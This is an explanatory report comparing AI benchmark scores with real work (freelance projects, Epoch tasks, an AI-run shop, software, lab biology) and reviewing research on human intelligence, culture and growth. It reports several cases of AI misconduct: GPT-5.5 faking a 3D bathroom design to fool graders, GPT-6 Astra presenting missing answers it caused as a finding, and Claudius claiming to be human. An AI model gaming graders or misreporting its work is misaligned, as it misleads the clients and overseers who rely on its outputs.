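| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

In the first round, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects, although it had scored 57% on the cognitive tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. The work Manus completed was worth $1,720 out of a possible $144,000, so it succeeded mainly on cheap projects. The judges found about 46% of the AI work poor in quality, 36% incomplete and 18% corrupted, with some pieces failing in several ways. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. The successes included sound effects for a video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

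By the summer of 2026, both the models and the test setup had improved. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the new setup. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a graphics processor if it needed one. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects the new setup as well as better models.

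The three models in that round had much the same setup, which makes them easier to compare with one another. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. However, the budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text.

The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The score thus more than doubled from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

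A jump of that size can come from a much smaller change in skill, because a project counts only if all of it is acceptable. Suppose a project has ten parts, and success on one part does not affect the others. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time completes about 2.4% of projects (0.69¹⁰), while one that gets each part right 92% of the time completes about 43%. Being a third more reliable on each part therefore lets the second agent complete nearly eighteen times as many projects. An automation rate near zero is thus weak evidence that a system is far from competent, and the rate can rise very quickly once it starts to increase.

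Other tests show the same effect. AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, consists of weeks-long office projects with information scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. On a later version of the test, the share of criteria met rose only from 61.5% for Fable 5.1 to 66.1% for Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's table.

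The Remote Labor Index has two important limits. It leaves out teamwork and conversations with clients, so an AI that completed every project might still be worse than people at much remote work. It also needs human judges, which makes it slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which ranked the models almost correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% instead of 6.3%. GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a redesigned bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file and looking at the crude model inside. The problem may grow, as Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly.

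### Epoch AI's own jobs

Staff at Epoch AI tried to hand over their own work to AI models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, collected tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded six leading models by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

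The models still failed every task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a colleague had submitted it. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

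Kelly Hong (2026) reported a similar result for newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

These are the tasks of one small research organisation, and the people whose jobs are in question set the standard. The set of tasks also changes. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always look hard, and the score will understate how much work AI has taken over.

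A high score on realistic tasks does not guarantee similar results in real work either. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses job tasks that hundreds of experts helped to write, and GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that the economic effects of AI nevertheless remained muted. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5% of the projects. The results probably differ because GDPval consists of separate tasks, while the Remote Labor Index requires whole freelance projects.

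### A shop with an AI manager

Profit is a simpler standard than a client's opinion, and Anthropic used it in an experiment called Project Vend. A modified version of Claude, which the staff named Claudius, ran a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the first phase the shop lost money, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and Claudius at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

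For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the original model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius customer-tracking software, a way to see its stock, and web search. Other AI agents joined the business, including a "CEO" named Seymour Cash. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The news site The Decoder attributes the improvement to better software and more bureaucracy, and adds that Claudius could still be manipulated and made legal errors.

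Project Vend shows that a system of models, software and procedures came to run a small shop at a profit. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from smarter models, because Anthropic kept changing the system and did not clearly separate the phases. The customers were also unusual because they worked for Anthropic, which built the AI manager, and enjoyed tricking it.

### Mathematics, software and biology

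Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics scale but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software scale. It therefore makes sense to compare scores with results one field at a time.

In mathematics, where the task is almost entirely thinking, AI systems' test scores agree well with what they achieve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and that it had already helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. Apart from computing power and the published literature, the main tool was a proof checker, a program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Its verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive a proof sounds or how many proofs it has already checked. A person still has to make sure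 that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about.

*Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the model's achievement was to write out a known argument in enough detail for a computer to verify. Anthropic had published the first complete version in September, after dozens of agents worked on it for 11 days. Fable 5.2 was about nine times faster, though it may have helped that a finished version already existed.

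These successes can't be used to calculate a success rate, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones on which the models make no progress.

A program has to reach users before it achieves anything, although software also looks like pure thought. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when far fewer people used such tools. The tools ranged from the autocomplete programs of 2022 to agents that work on their own for long stretches.

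| Measure | Increase after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,600% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

The gains shrink at every step towards the user. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months.

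They explain the pattern by human bottlenecks, since people still review the code and manage the releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, at 0.25. Zero would mean not at all. In a simple version with two equally weighted inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula:

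output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs, code and review, start at 1, so output does too. If code rises to 2.8 and review stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. If code becomes unlimited, output rises only to 1.26. Demirer and colleagues use a longer chain of stages, but this version shows why much more code can add so little output.

Demirer and colleagues did not randomly assign the tools, so some of the gain may come from developers who adopted AI just as they became busier. The researchers tried to rule this out by checking earlier activity and running the same analysis on tools without AI. They could not measure code quality directly and had little information about software that companies write for their own use.

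In laboratory biology, the gap is wider. By 2025, leading models were beating specialists on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI answered about 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

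Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in all, the results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide margin of error. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

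The participants were beginners using models from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about what an expert could do with AI, or what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026.

### Two explanations for the gap

AI systems might do better on tests than at real work because something other than thinking limits their results, such as a lack of manual skill, laboratory time, code reviewers or customers. Or the tests might leave out some of the thinking that the work requires. For example, a freelancer has to notice that a drawing looks wrong, guess what the client meant by a vague sentence, and remember a detail from a message sent three weeks ago. Few benchmarks test these skills well.

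These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the bottleneck is a shortage of reviewers or people with hands-on experience, a more intelligent model will add little until there are more of them. If the model lacks a cognitive skill, a better model could close the gap without any change in its surroundings.

On freelance projects, the evidence suggests that the agents failed because they lacked skills. They had the brief, the files and, by 2026, the software and a whole day to use it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to weaknesses in the model, especially its inability to check its own work and fix the mistakes. The errors on AA-Briefcase also suggest missing skills. Weaker models overlook relevant files, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can only be found by combining several sources. Epoch's example of the text allowance shows a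 failure of judgment that extra equipment would not have prevented.

Software and laboratory work fit the other explanation better, but not perfectly. Novices using AI did much better on computer tasks than in the laboratory, which suggests that manual skill and practice matter. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong advice on one of the tasks, which is a cognitive failure.

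### Experiments that could separate them

To decide between the explanations, researchers can keep the model and vary its tools, or keep the tools and use a stronger model.

Mazeika and colleagues ran a small test of the first kind. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects (four) when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% (two) when it could also operate a graphical desktop. The extra access did not help, apparently because the model could not use it well, but a difference of two projects could easily be chance.

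This kind of test is also hard to interpret because better tools can do part of the reasoning, as the adapted software may have done in Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3. In the summer round of the Remote Labor Index, the test setup included a reviewing agent whose job was to find mistakes, a skill the working agent lacked. If adding such a reviewer improves results, that doesn't show that the original model already had enough cognitive ability. Experiments should vary tools that only carry out actions, such as design software, separately from tools that do some of the reasoning.

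Robotics offers a good example of comparing models with the tools kept fixed. RoboDojo is a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 beat the other leading models running on the same software. Anthropic's figures are 64.9% for Fable 5.2, 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A better model did much better with the same arms, so success at moving objects does not depend only on the body. A real robot in a cluttered kitchen would add problems, such as worn motors, that a simulation leaves out.

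The best design would combine both changes by testing an older and a newer model, each with a basic and a rich set of tools, on the same projects with the same human judges. If tools are the bottleneck, the older model should improve a lot with the rich set, and the newer model should do little better than the older one when both have the basic set. If cognitive skill is the bottleneck, the newer model should do much better than the older one with either set. If skill and tools amplify each other, as Gloor supposed in the argument about lions, the newer model should gain more from the rich set than the older one.

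Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help, but adding a third group would help more. Its members would get advice from an experienced biologist, who could answer questions but not touch anything. If they failed about as often as everyone else, beginners must be failing for some reason other than a lack of good advice, and no model that only gives advice could help them much. If most of them succeeded, the models of 2025 were worse advisers than a human expert, and better models might be enough to help beginners succeed.

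A software company could give some teams a stronger model and others more people to review code, then compare how many releases each group ships. Even then, the effects of model ability and reviewer numbers would be hard to separate. People review AI-written code largely because it contains mistakes, so a model that made fewer mistakes would need less review. The shortage of reviewers is a bottleneck today, but how long it lasts depends partly on how good the models become.

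## How much of human success comes from cognitive ability

People on both sides of the argument about AI can cite human experience. The cleverest people seldom hold the most power, which suggests that cognitive ability matters little. But humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, which suggests that it matters enormously. These observations are compatible because humans and chimpanzees differ in cognitive ability far more than any two people do.

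### Education and income

Researchers have compared people's test scores with their later success since the early twentieth century, usually reporting the result as a correlation. A correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and income means that people one standard deviation above average in intelligence (15 points on the IQ scale) earn, on average, 0.3 standard deviations more than the mean income. If both followed a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would earn more about 60% of the time.

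Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, combined studies that tested people and later recorded their education, occupation and income. He also collected other researchers' meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. The last column of the table converts his correlations into the chance that, in a pair of people, the person with the higher test score does better than the other, again assuming bell curves.

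| Outcome | Studies or samples | Correlation with intelligence | Higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 59 | 0.56 | 69% |
| Level of occupation | 45 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Productivity of a group the person leads | 14 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Becoming a leader in a group | 65 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Income | 31 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Success in negotiation | 5 | 0.07 | 52% |
| Happiness | 19 | 0.05 | 52% |

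The income figure covers 58,758 people, and most of Strenze's data come from the United States. The figure is low partly because some samples were very young. The correlation between intelligence and income was 0.01 for people aged 20 to 24 and 0.31 for those aged 35 to 39, probably because many of the most able people are still studying in their early twenties. When Strenze included only people who took the test before age 19 and whose income was measured after age 29, the correlation was 0.23. Parents' income predicted a person's income about as well as intelligence did.

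These correlations don't show that thinking well caused people's higher incomes. Strenze describes two other explanations. Prosperous parents may improve both their children's test scores and their careers, or colleges and employers may use the scores to decide whom to admit or hire. The first can't fully explain the correlations, because intelligence still predicts success in studies that take account of parents' education, occupation and income. Strenze found little research on the second. The second would also apply to AI, since a company that picks a model for its high benchmark score gives that model access whether or not the score reflects its ability.

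### Performance at work

For years, the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a summary that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. That figure included a large upward correction because employers can usually judge the performance of only the people they hired. If they hired only high scorers, their staff's scores cover a narrow range, which makes the correlation lower than it would be among all the applicants.

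Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had applied this correction to the wrong studies. If a company hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of its staff's scores is 60% of the applicants', and the correction multiplies the correlation by up to 1.67. If the company instead hires on interviews that correlate 0.5 or less with the test, the standard deviation usually stays above 90% of the applicants', so there is little to correct. About 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had probably chosen by some other method.

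Without the excessive correction, the estimate fell to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranked structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, above intelligence tests, with a correlation of 0.42. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis of studies from this century covering 40,740 people, found a still lower correlation for cognitive ability, 0.22 after corrections and 0.16 before.

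Other psychologists dispute the new estimates. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend correcting studies of existing employees. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* points out that employers often do select for intelligence, and objects that Sackett and colleagues did not account for how complex the jobs were. The dispute continued in 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

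Part of the disagreement is about what counts as good performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a US Army project in which cognitive ability correlated only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers, but 0.65 with proficiency at general soldiering tasks, after correcting both figures for the narrow range of scores. If ability predicts how well people do a task much better than it predicts what their colleagues think of them, a correlation with ratings understates its effect on the work. That correlation may still be the right figure for predicting promotion, which depends on those colleagues.

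### Chief executives, politicians and top earners

Swedish records give a much more detailed picture of people with power. Military service was compulsory, so nearly every man born between 1951 and 1978 took an intelligence test at 18. Psychologists also interviewed these men and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the results for 1.3 million of these men, 26,000 of whom later ran companies. Half of the chief executives of large companies came from the top 17% of men for cognitive ability, so a man in that group was about five times as likely as other men to get such a job. The psychologist's rating predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. Height also helped, but less than cognitive ability. So Swedish chief executives, at least, don't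 fit Patel's guess that extreme power might correlate more weakly with abstract reasoning than with height.

However, a high score was far from enough to make someone a chief executive. Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, the psychologist's rating and height into one score. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 5% on this score, but male managers who scored higher than that and did not run a large company during the seven years of the study outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one. The three traits explained only about a tenth of these executives' extra pay. The research news site Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the cleverest people may not want such a stressful job.

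Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament were also, on average, cleverer and better leaders than the population they represented, according to *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). This held after accounting for family background, so privileged families producing both high scores and political careers can't be the whole explanation. The politicians' parents were very similar to everyone else's in earnings and social class.

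Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) argue in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* that ability stops mattering at the very top of the wage scale. They compared the test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), the researchers think luck and social background probably play a large role, but the study covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

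The levelling-off did not appear in Finland or Norway. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) repeated the comparison with Finnish conscripts and found that average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. Men in the top 1% of earners scored, on average, at the 80th percentile, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. *Steeper at the Top*, a later study by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, covered over 350,000 men from each country. It found that the top 1% of earners scored a full standard deviation above median earners, and that almost none of them had very low scores (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024).

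Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. He had counted business income as well as wages, but did not claim that this explained the difference. The studies agree more than their titles suggest. In all of them, the average top earner scores roughly one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115, which about one person in six exceeds.

Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how clever high earners are, which is a different question from how much clever people earn. Even if average ability levels off among high earners, extra ability could still raise a person's chances of becoming one. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) addressed the second question. It used four studies that followed 48,558 Americans and Britons to test the popular idea that intelligence stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of 100 or 120. For most outcomes,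 it found a steady upward trend or practically no effect, with hardly any sign of a turning point. Ability accounted for between 0.2% and 26% of the variation, depending on the outcome.

### Why ability seems to matter less among the successful

Selection lowers correlations among successful people, just as it does in the studies of job performance. Suppose cognitive ability correlates at 0.5 with success at a job among all applicants. If the employer hires only the top half by ability, the correlation among those hired falls to about 0.33, even though ability helps each of them as much as before.

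Selecting on several qualities at once can lower the correlation further. If a company promotes only managers whose scores for ability and drive, each out of ten, add up to at least twelve, a manager with an ability of four needs a drive of at least eight, while one with an ability of nine needs only three. Among the promoted managers, those with less ability therefore tend to have more drive, so someone who looked only at them might conclude that ability doesn't matter or is even a disadvantage.

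This is why the remark that physicists don't run the world is weak evidence. The Swedish studies make a better comparison, between people who gained power and people who did not, and in that comparison ability clearly helps. But they don't support the claim that the most able person will gain the most power. Vinding gives the example of John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who reportedly wanted to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union without delay. Vinding doubts that putting him in charge would have been a good way to gain control of the world.

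### Apes, toddlers and lost explorers

Comparing species avoids the problem of a narrow range. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call et al., 2007) compared 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same set of tests. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward hidden under a moving cup, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing finger, or copying someone's solution to a problem.

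| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% correct | about 74% correct |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

The toddlers understood space, quantity and cause about as well as the chimpanzees did, although their brains were already much larger. They were far better at learning from others, especially at copying a solution. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills let children acquire other skills later.

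The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that a human had tested both the children and the apes, so only the children were dealing with their own species. This could have exaggerated the gap on the social tasks, though it would not explain why the apes did so well on the physical ones. The children were also very young, and human adults reason about the physical world much better than chimpanzees do. But adults have had years of instruction, which is the advantage the experiment aimed to remove.

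In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success mostly to culture. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people there lived partly on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground and prepared in a particular way. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of nardoo without following the whole method, grew weaker and died. A companion, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The method probably removed much of a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Nobody had to know that for the method to work, and Burke and Wills, though intelligent and in need of food, did not work the method out.

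Henrich also describes groups that lost technology. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Inuit in north-western Greenland. The survivors' cognitive ability had not changed, but they could no longer make kayaks or bows. They went without them for decades, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make both again.

Vinding makes a similar argument about all of recent history. People went from stone tools to spacecraft in the last 20,000 years, but human brains do not seem to have improved much in that time. Some groups who lived before that period may have had brains 15 to 20% larger than today's average. He concludes that people overcame the bottlenecks through better tools and culture rather than better minds.

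That argument is sound about individual minds, but it leaves out how many there were. The world's population grew from a few million to more than eight billion, so total human thinking grew more than a thousandfold, and writing and printing let people combine it. History therefore shows that the extra thinking can come from more people instead of cleverer ones, not that progress can happen without more cognitive work. This matters for AI because a company can add cognitive work by running more copies of a model.

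### Techne

Jebari and Lundborg distinguish intelligence from techne, the ability to solve problems using technology, and argue that techne varies more from person to person. A steadily improving machine would therefore take longer to go from the level of the least capable person to that of the most capable in techne than in intelligence. So they expect AI to overtake humans gradually, and they think human organisations could keep it under control.

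People's techne varies widely. A farmer with a plough and an engineer with a design office, a supplier network and a budget may have similar IQs, but the engineer can accomplish vastly more. However, the conclusion about speed also assumes that machines must move through that whole range gradually. People's techne differs so much partly because of training, tools and position, and an AI system can get some of these immediately. A model learns from much of what people have written, and its operators can give it the engineer's software in an afternoon. They can't give it a factory, a professional licence or other people's trust as quickly, so the argument is more convincing for work that needs those things than for writing software.

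### A threshold for culture

Vinding quotes Gloor's answer to the argument from culture, which is that lions and chimpanzees fall below a threshold of intelligence, and that anyone above it can get all the benefits of culture. The ape experiment supports part of this. Henrich attributes most of human success to culture, but only a species with the right cognitive ability could have a culture like that, and copying a solution is a cognitive skill. If so, a fairly small change in a mind might have had enormous consequences.

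A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that each generation invents a fixed number of useful things and learns a fraction f of what the generation before it knew:

knowledge in the next generation = f × knowledge now + new inventions

Knowledge grows until losses balance inventions, at a level equal to the number of inventions divided by (1 − f), where f is the fraction of existing knowledge each generation learns. If each generation makes 10 inventions and learns half of what came before, knowledge settles at 20. If it learns 90%, knowledge settles at 100, and if it learns 99%, at 1,000. Making people twice as inventive doubles these figures, while raising f from 90% to 99% multiplies knowledge by ten, even though the change would look small on a test of copying. The model also fits the Greenland Inuit, whose f fell sharply when the people who knew how to build kayaks died.

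Vinding replied that a single threshold is too simple. People don't all benefit equally from culture, and some of what helps them, such as good looks or an attractive voice, has nothing to do with intelligence. He thinks progress comes from passing many thresholds at different times. For example, better materials make it easier to harness energy, which leads to better knowledge and materials.

Both can be right, because the model has a threshold for learning from others but doesn't cover what a society must build before its inventions can lead to further inventions. Gloor's reply weakens the argument from culture that cognitive ability was never very important, but it doesn't show that another threshold lies above the human level. In the model, the large gains come from losing less of what earlier generations knew, and humans with libraries already lose little. An AI system might gain something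 comparable if every copy could keep and share what any copy had learned. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, so it was far from being able to do this.

### The ability of whole populations

Patel argues that cognitive ability matters much more to a group than to any one of its members, an idea he takes from Garett Jones, the economist who wrote *Hive Mind*. People with higher IQs earn only modestly more, but countries with higher average scores do much better, because clever people's work benefits those around them. Jones thinks cleverer societies also save more and cooperate better. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks this helped it build an empire.

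Many comparisons between countries rely on bad data. The best-known collection of national IQs comes from the psychologist Richard Lynn, who claimed that races differ genetically in intelligence, and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. Their 2002 book covered 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and they estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. The figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies of sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ of about 80 by British norms. Lynn and Vanhanen, who left out many studies with higher scores, had put it at about 70.

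A correlation between national test scores and national wealth can reflect the effect of wealth on scores as well as the reverse, because richer countries have better schools, food and health care, all of which raise scores. Better data would not settle which way the cause runs. Average scores can also rise much too fast for genetic change to explain. In Terviö's data, the average on the Finnish army's nine-step scale rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 before the army reset the scale for men born about thirteen years later. One step is half a standard deviation, so the gain was roughly six IQ points.

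The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found a similar pattern in international school tests, which sample countries far more carefully. Countries with better results had faster economic growth in the decades after 1960. But those tests measure what pupils have learned, so they don't separate cognitive ability from good schooling. How strongly a population's average ability drives its success remains uncertain. Trevithick's engine was useful to people who never met him, so one person's thinking can benefit many others whatever these comparisons show.

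The group-level argument implies that individual human careers are a poor guide to AI's total effects. A model's designs could make its users or owner much richer, as Trevithick's engine did for others, without giving the model any power. But copies of an AI system could work together, and might coordinate more easily than people because they can exchange information quickly and share the same training.

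### Beyond the human range

The human studies support two claims about AI fairly well. More cognitive ability tends to help with a wide range of goals, and even the highest levels found in people don't guarantee success without other things, such as drive, position and luck. The studies are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the size measured in people depends on how much people differ.

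Suppose success is the sum of two independent factors, ability and circumstances, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The correlation between ability and success is then 1/√(1 + 9), or about 0.32. Now suppose that AI systems join the population and widen the standard deviation of ability to 6. Each point of ability still adds the same amount to success, but the correlation rises to 6/√(36 + 9), or about 0.89. A very large difference in ability could therefore have a very large effect on success even if the correlation among people is weak.

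The example assumes that every extra point is equally useful, which the human studies can't test. Brown, Wai and Chabris found no levelling-off in the benefits of higher scores, but only within the range of scores that people get. Beyond that range, extra ability could become nearly useless for some goals if a bottleneck such as factory capacity limits progress. It could also become far more useful if it makes something new possible, as it apparently did when our ancestors became able to learn from others.

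An IQ score can't describe a system that far out, because the scale expresses how rare a score is among people. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10²² would reach an IQ of 250, which is ten standard deviations above average. No test could establish such a score, because there are no people to compare it with. Extending Strenze's correlation of 0.20 to that score would predict an income two standard deviations above average, or about the top 2% of earners. Neither this projection nor the human takeover from the apes is a forecast for AI.

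Almost everyone in the human studies had a body, legal rights, the ability to open a bank account, and decades to build trust. An AI system may lack all of these but be able to work day and night as thousands of copies. Nobody studied had this combination of advantages and disadvantages, so the studies can't show how much cognitive ability would help such a system.

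## Estimating how much faster progress goes when thinking becomes cheap

An AI system working as thousands of copies would make thinking abundant, while laboratories, chips, energy and time stayed scarce. The speed of progress would then depend on how well extra thinking could make up for the shortage of those other resources, a question economists can help answer.

### Vinding's two models

Vinding described two models of growth at opposite ends of a spectrum. In Model 1, people's cognitive abilities are by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological growth. Once machines surpass people at enough of these abilities, the bottleneck disappears and the economy might double every few months or weeks. In Model 2, cognitive ability is one important bottleneck among many, alongside energy, manufacturing and the machines that make other machines. AI overtakes people at one task after another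 over decades, and growth stays close to existing trends. Vinding places Yudkowsky and Bostrom near Model 1 and Naam and Chollet near Model 2. He finds Model 2 more plausible, and thinks there is less than a 20% chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year.

Vinding's main evidence is the slowdown in world growth. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% a year in the 2010s. Over the same decades, computers far surpassed people at arithmetic and memory and took on a growing share of design, calculation and manufacturing. He argues that growth should have risen if human cognitive ability had been the main bottleneck. The slowdown also breaks a historical pattern. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and in earlier history three doublings always left it growing faster.

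Vinding adds that many technologies are close to physical limits. Electric motors, pumps and power lines often waste only about a tenth of their energy. Solar cell efficiency has risen forty-fold since the nineteenth century and can at most double from here. A reader of his post called the motors and pumps cherry-picked. When it is 10°C colder outdoors than indoors, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, while current ones deliver about four. A typical field turns about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food.

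Physical limits rule out repeating some past gains, but they don't show how much room is left overall. The record of past growth is better evidence, though mainly against a simple form of Model 1 in which any superhuman skill speeds up growth. Explosive growth might require machines to surpass people at particular skills, such as planning or writing code. Vinding considered this possibility but thought chip production would still limit growth, because it depends mostly on other hardware.

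### Copying workers

One commenter on Vinding's post accepted almost all of his argument but still found explosive growth plausible. Growth could explode, in the commenter's view, even if cognitive ability is a modest part of the ability to achieve goals and machines overtake people gradually. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. On this view, the loop broke when people began having fewer children, which would also explain the slowdown since the 1960s. AI could restart the loop because investors can pay for more AI workers, which might be ready in days. Training a person takes about twenty years, and nobody can invest in creating more people and collect the profit.

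Vinding answered that a growing AI workforce would need equally explosive growth in hardware, and he saw nothing that would cause it. The number of robots in use was rising by roughly 12% a year. The commenter replied that a technology's growth before it beats the alternatives is a poor guide to its growth afterwards. For example, the current rate of building fusion plants wouldn't predict the rate once fusion became the cheapest source of power. Vinding did not accept the comparison, because robots already do a lot of useful work and are overtaking people one task at a time.

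Both agree that thinking needs other inputs, but they disagree about how far cheap AI labour could replace those inputs or produce more of them.

### Putting a number on it

The first half of that disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for AI output and human effort in software. Wheels and frames in a bicycle factory have an elasticity of 0, because extra wheels don't help once the frames run out, while two brands of the same petrol have a very high one. In the simplest formula with two inputs, thinking (C) and everything else (K), output is:

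Y = [0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

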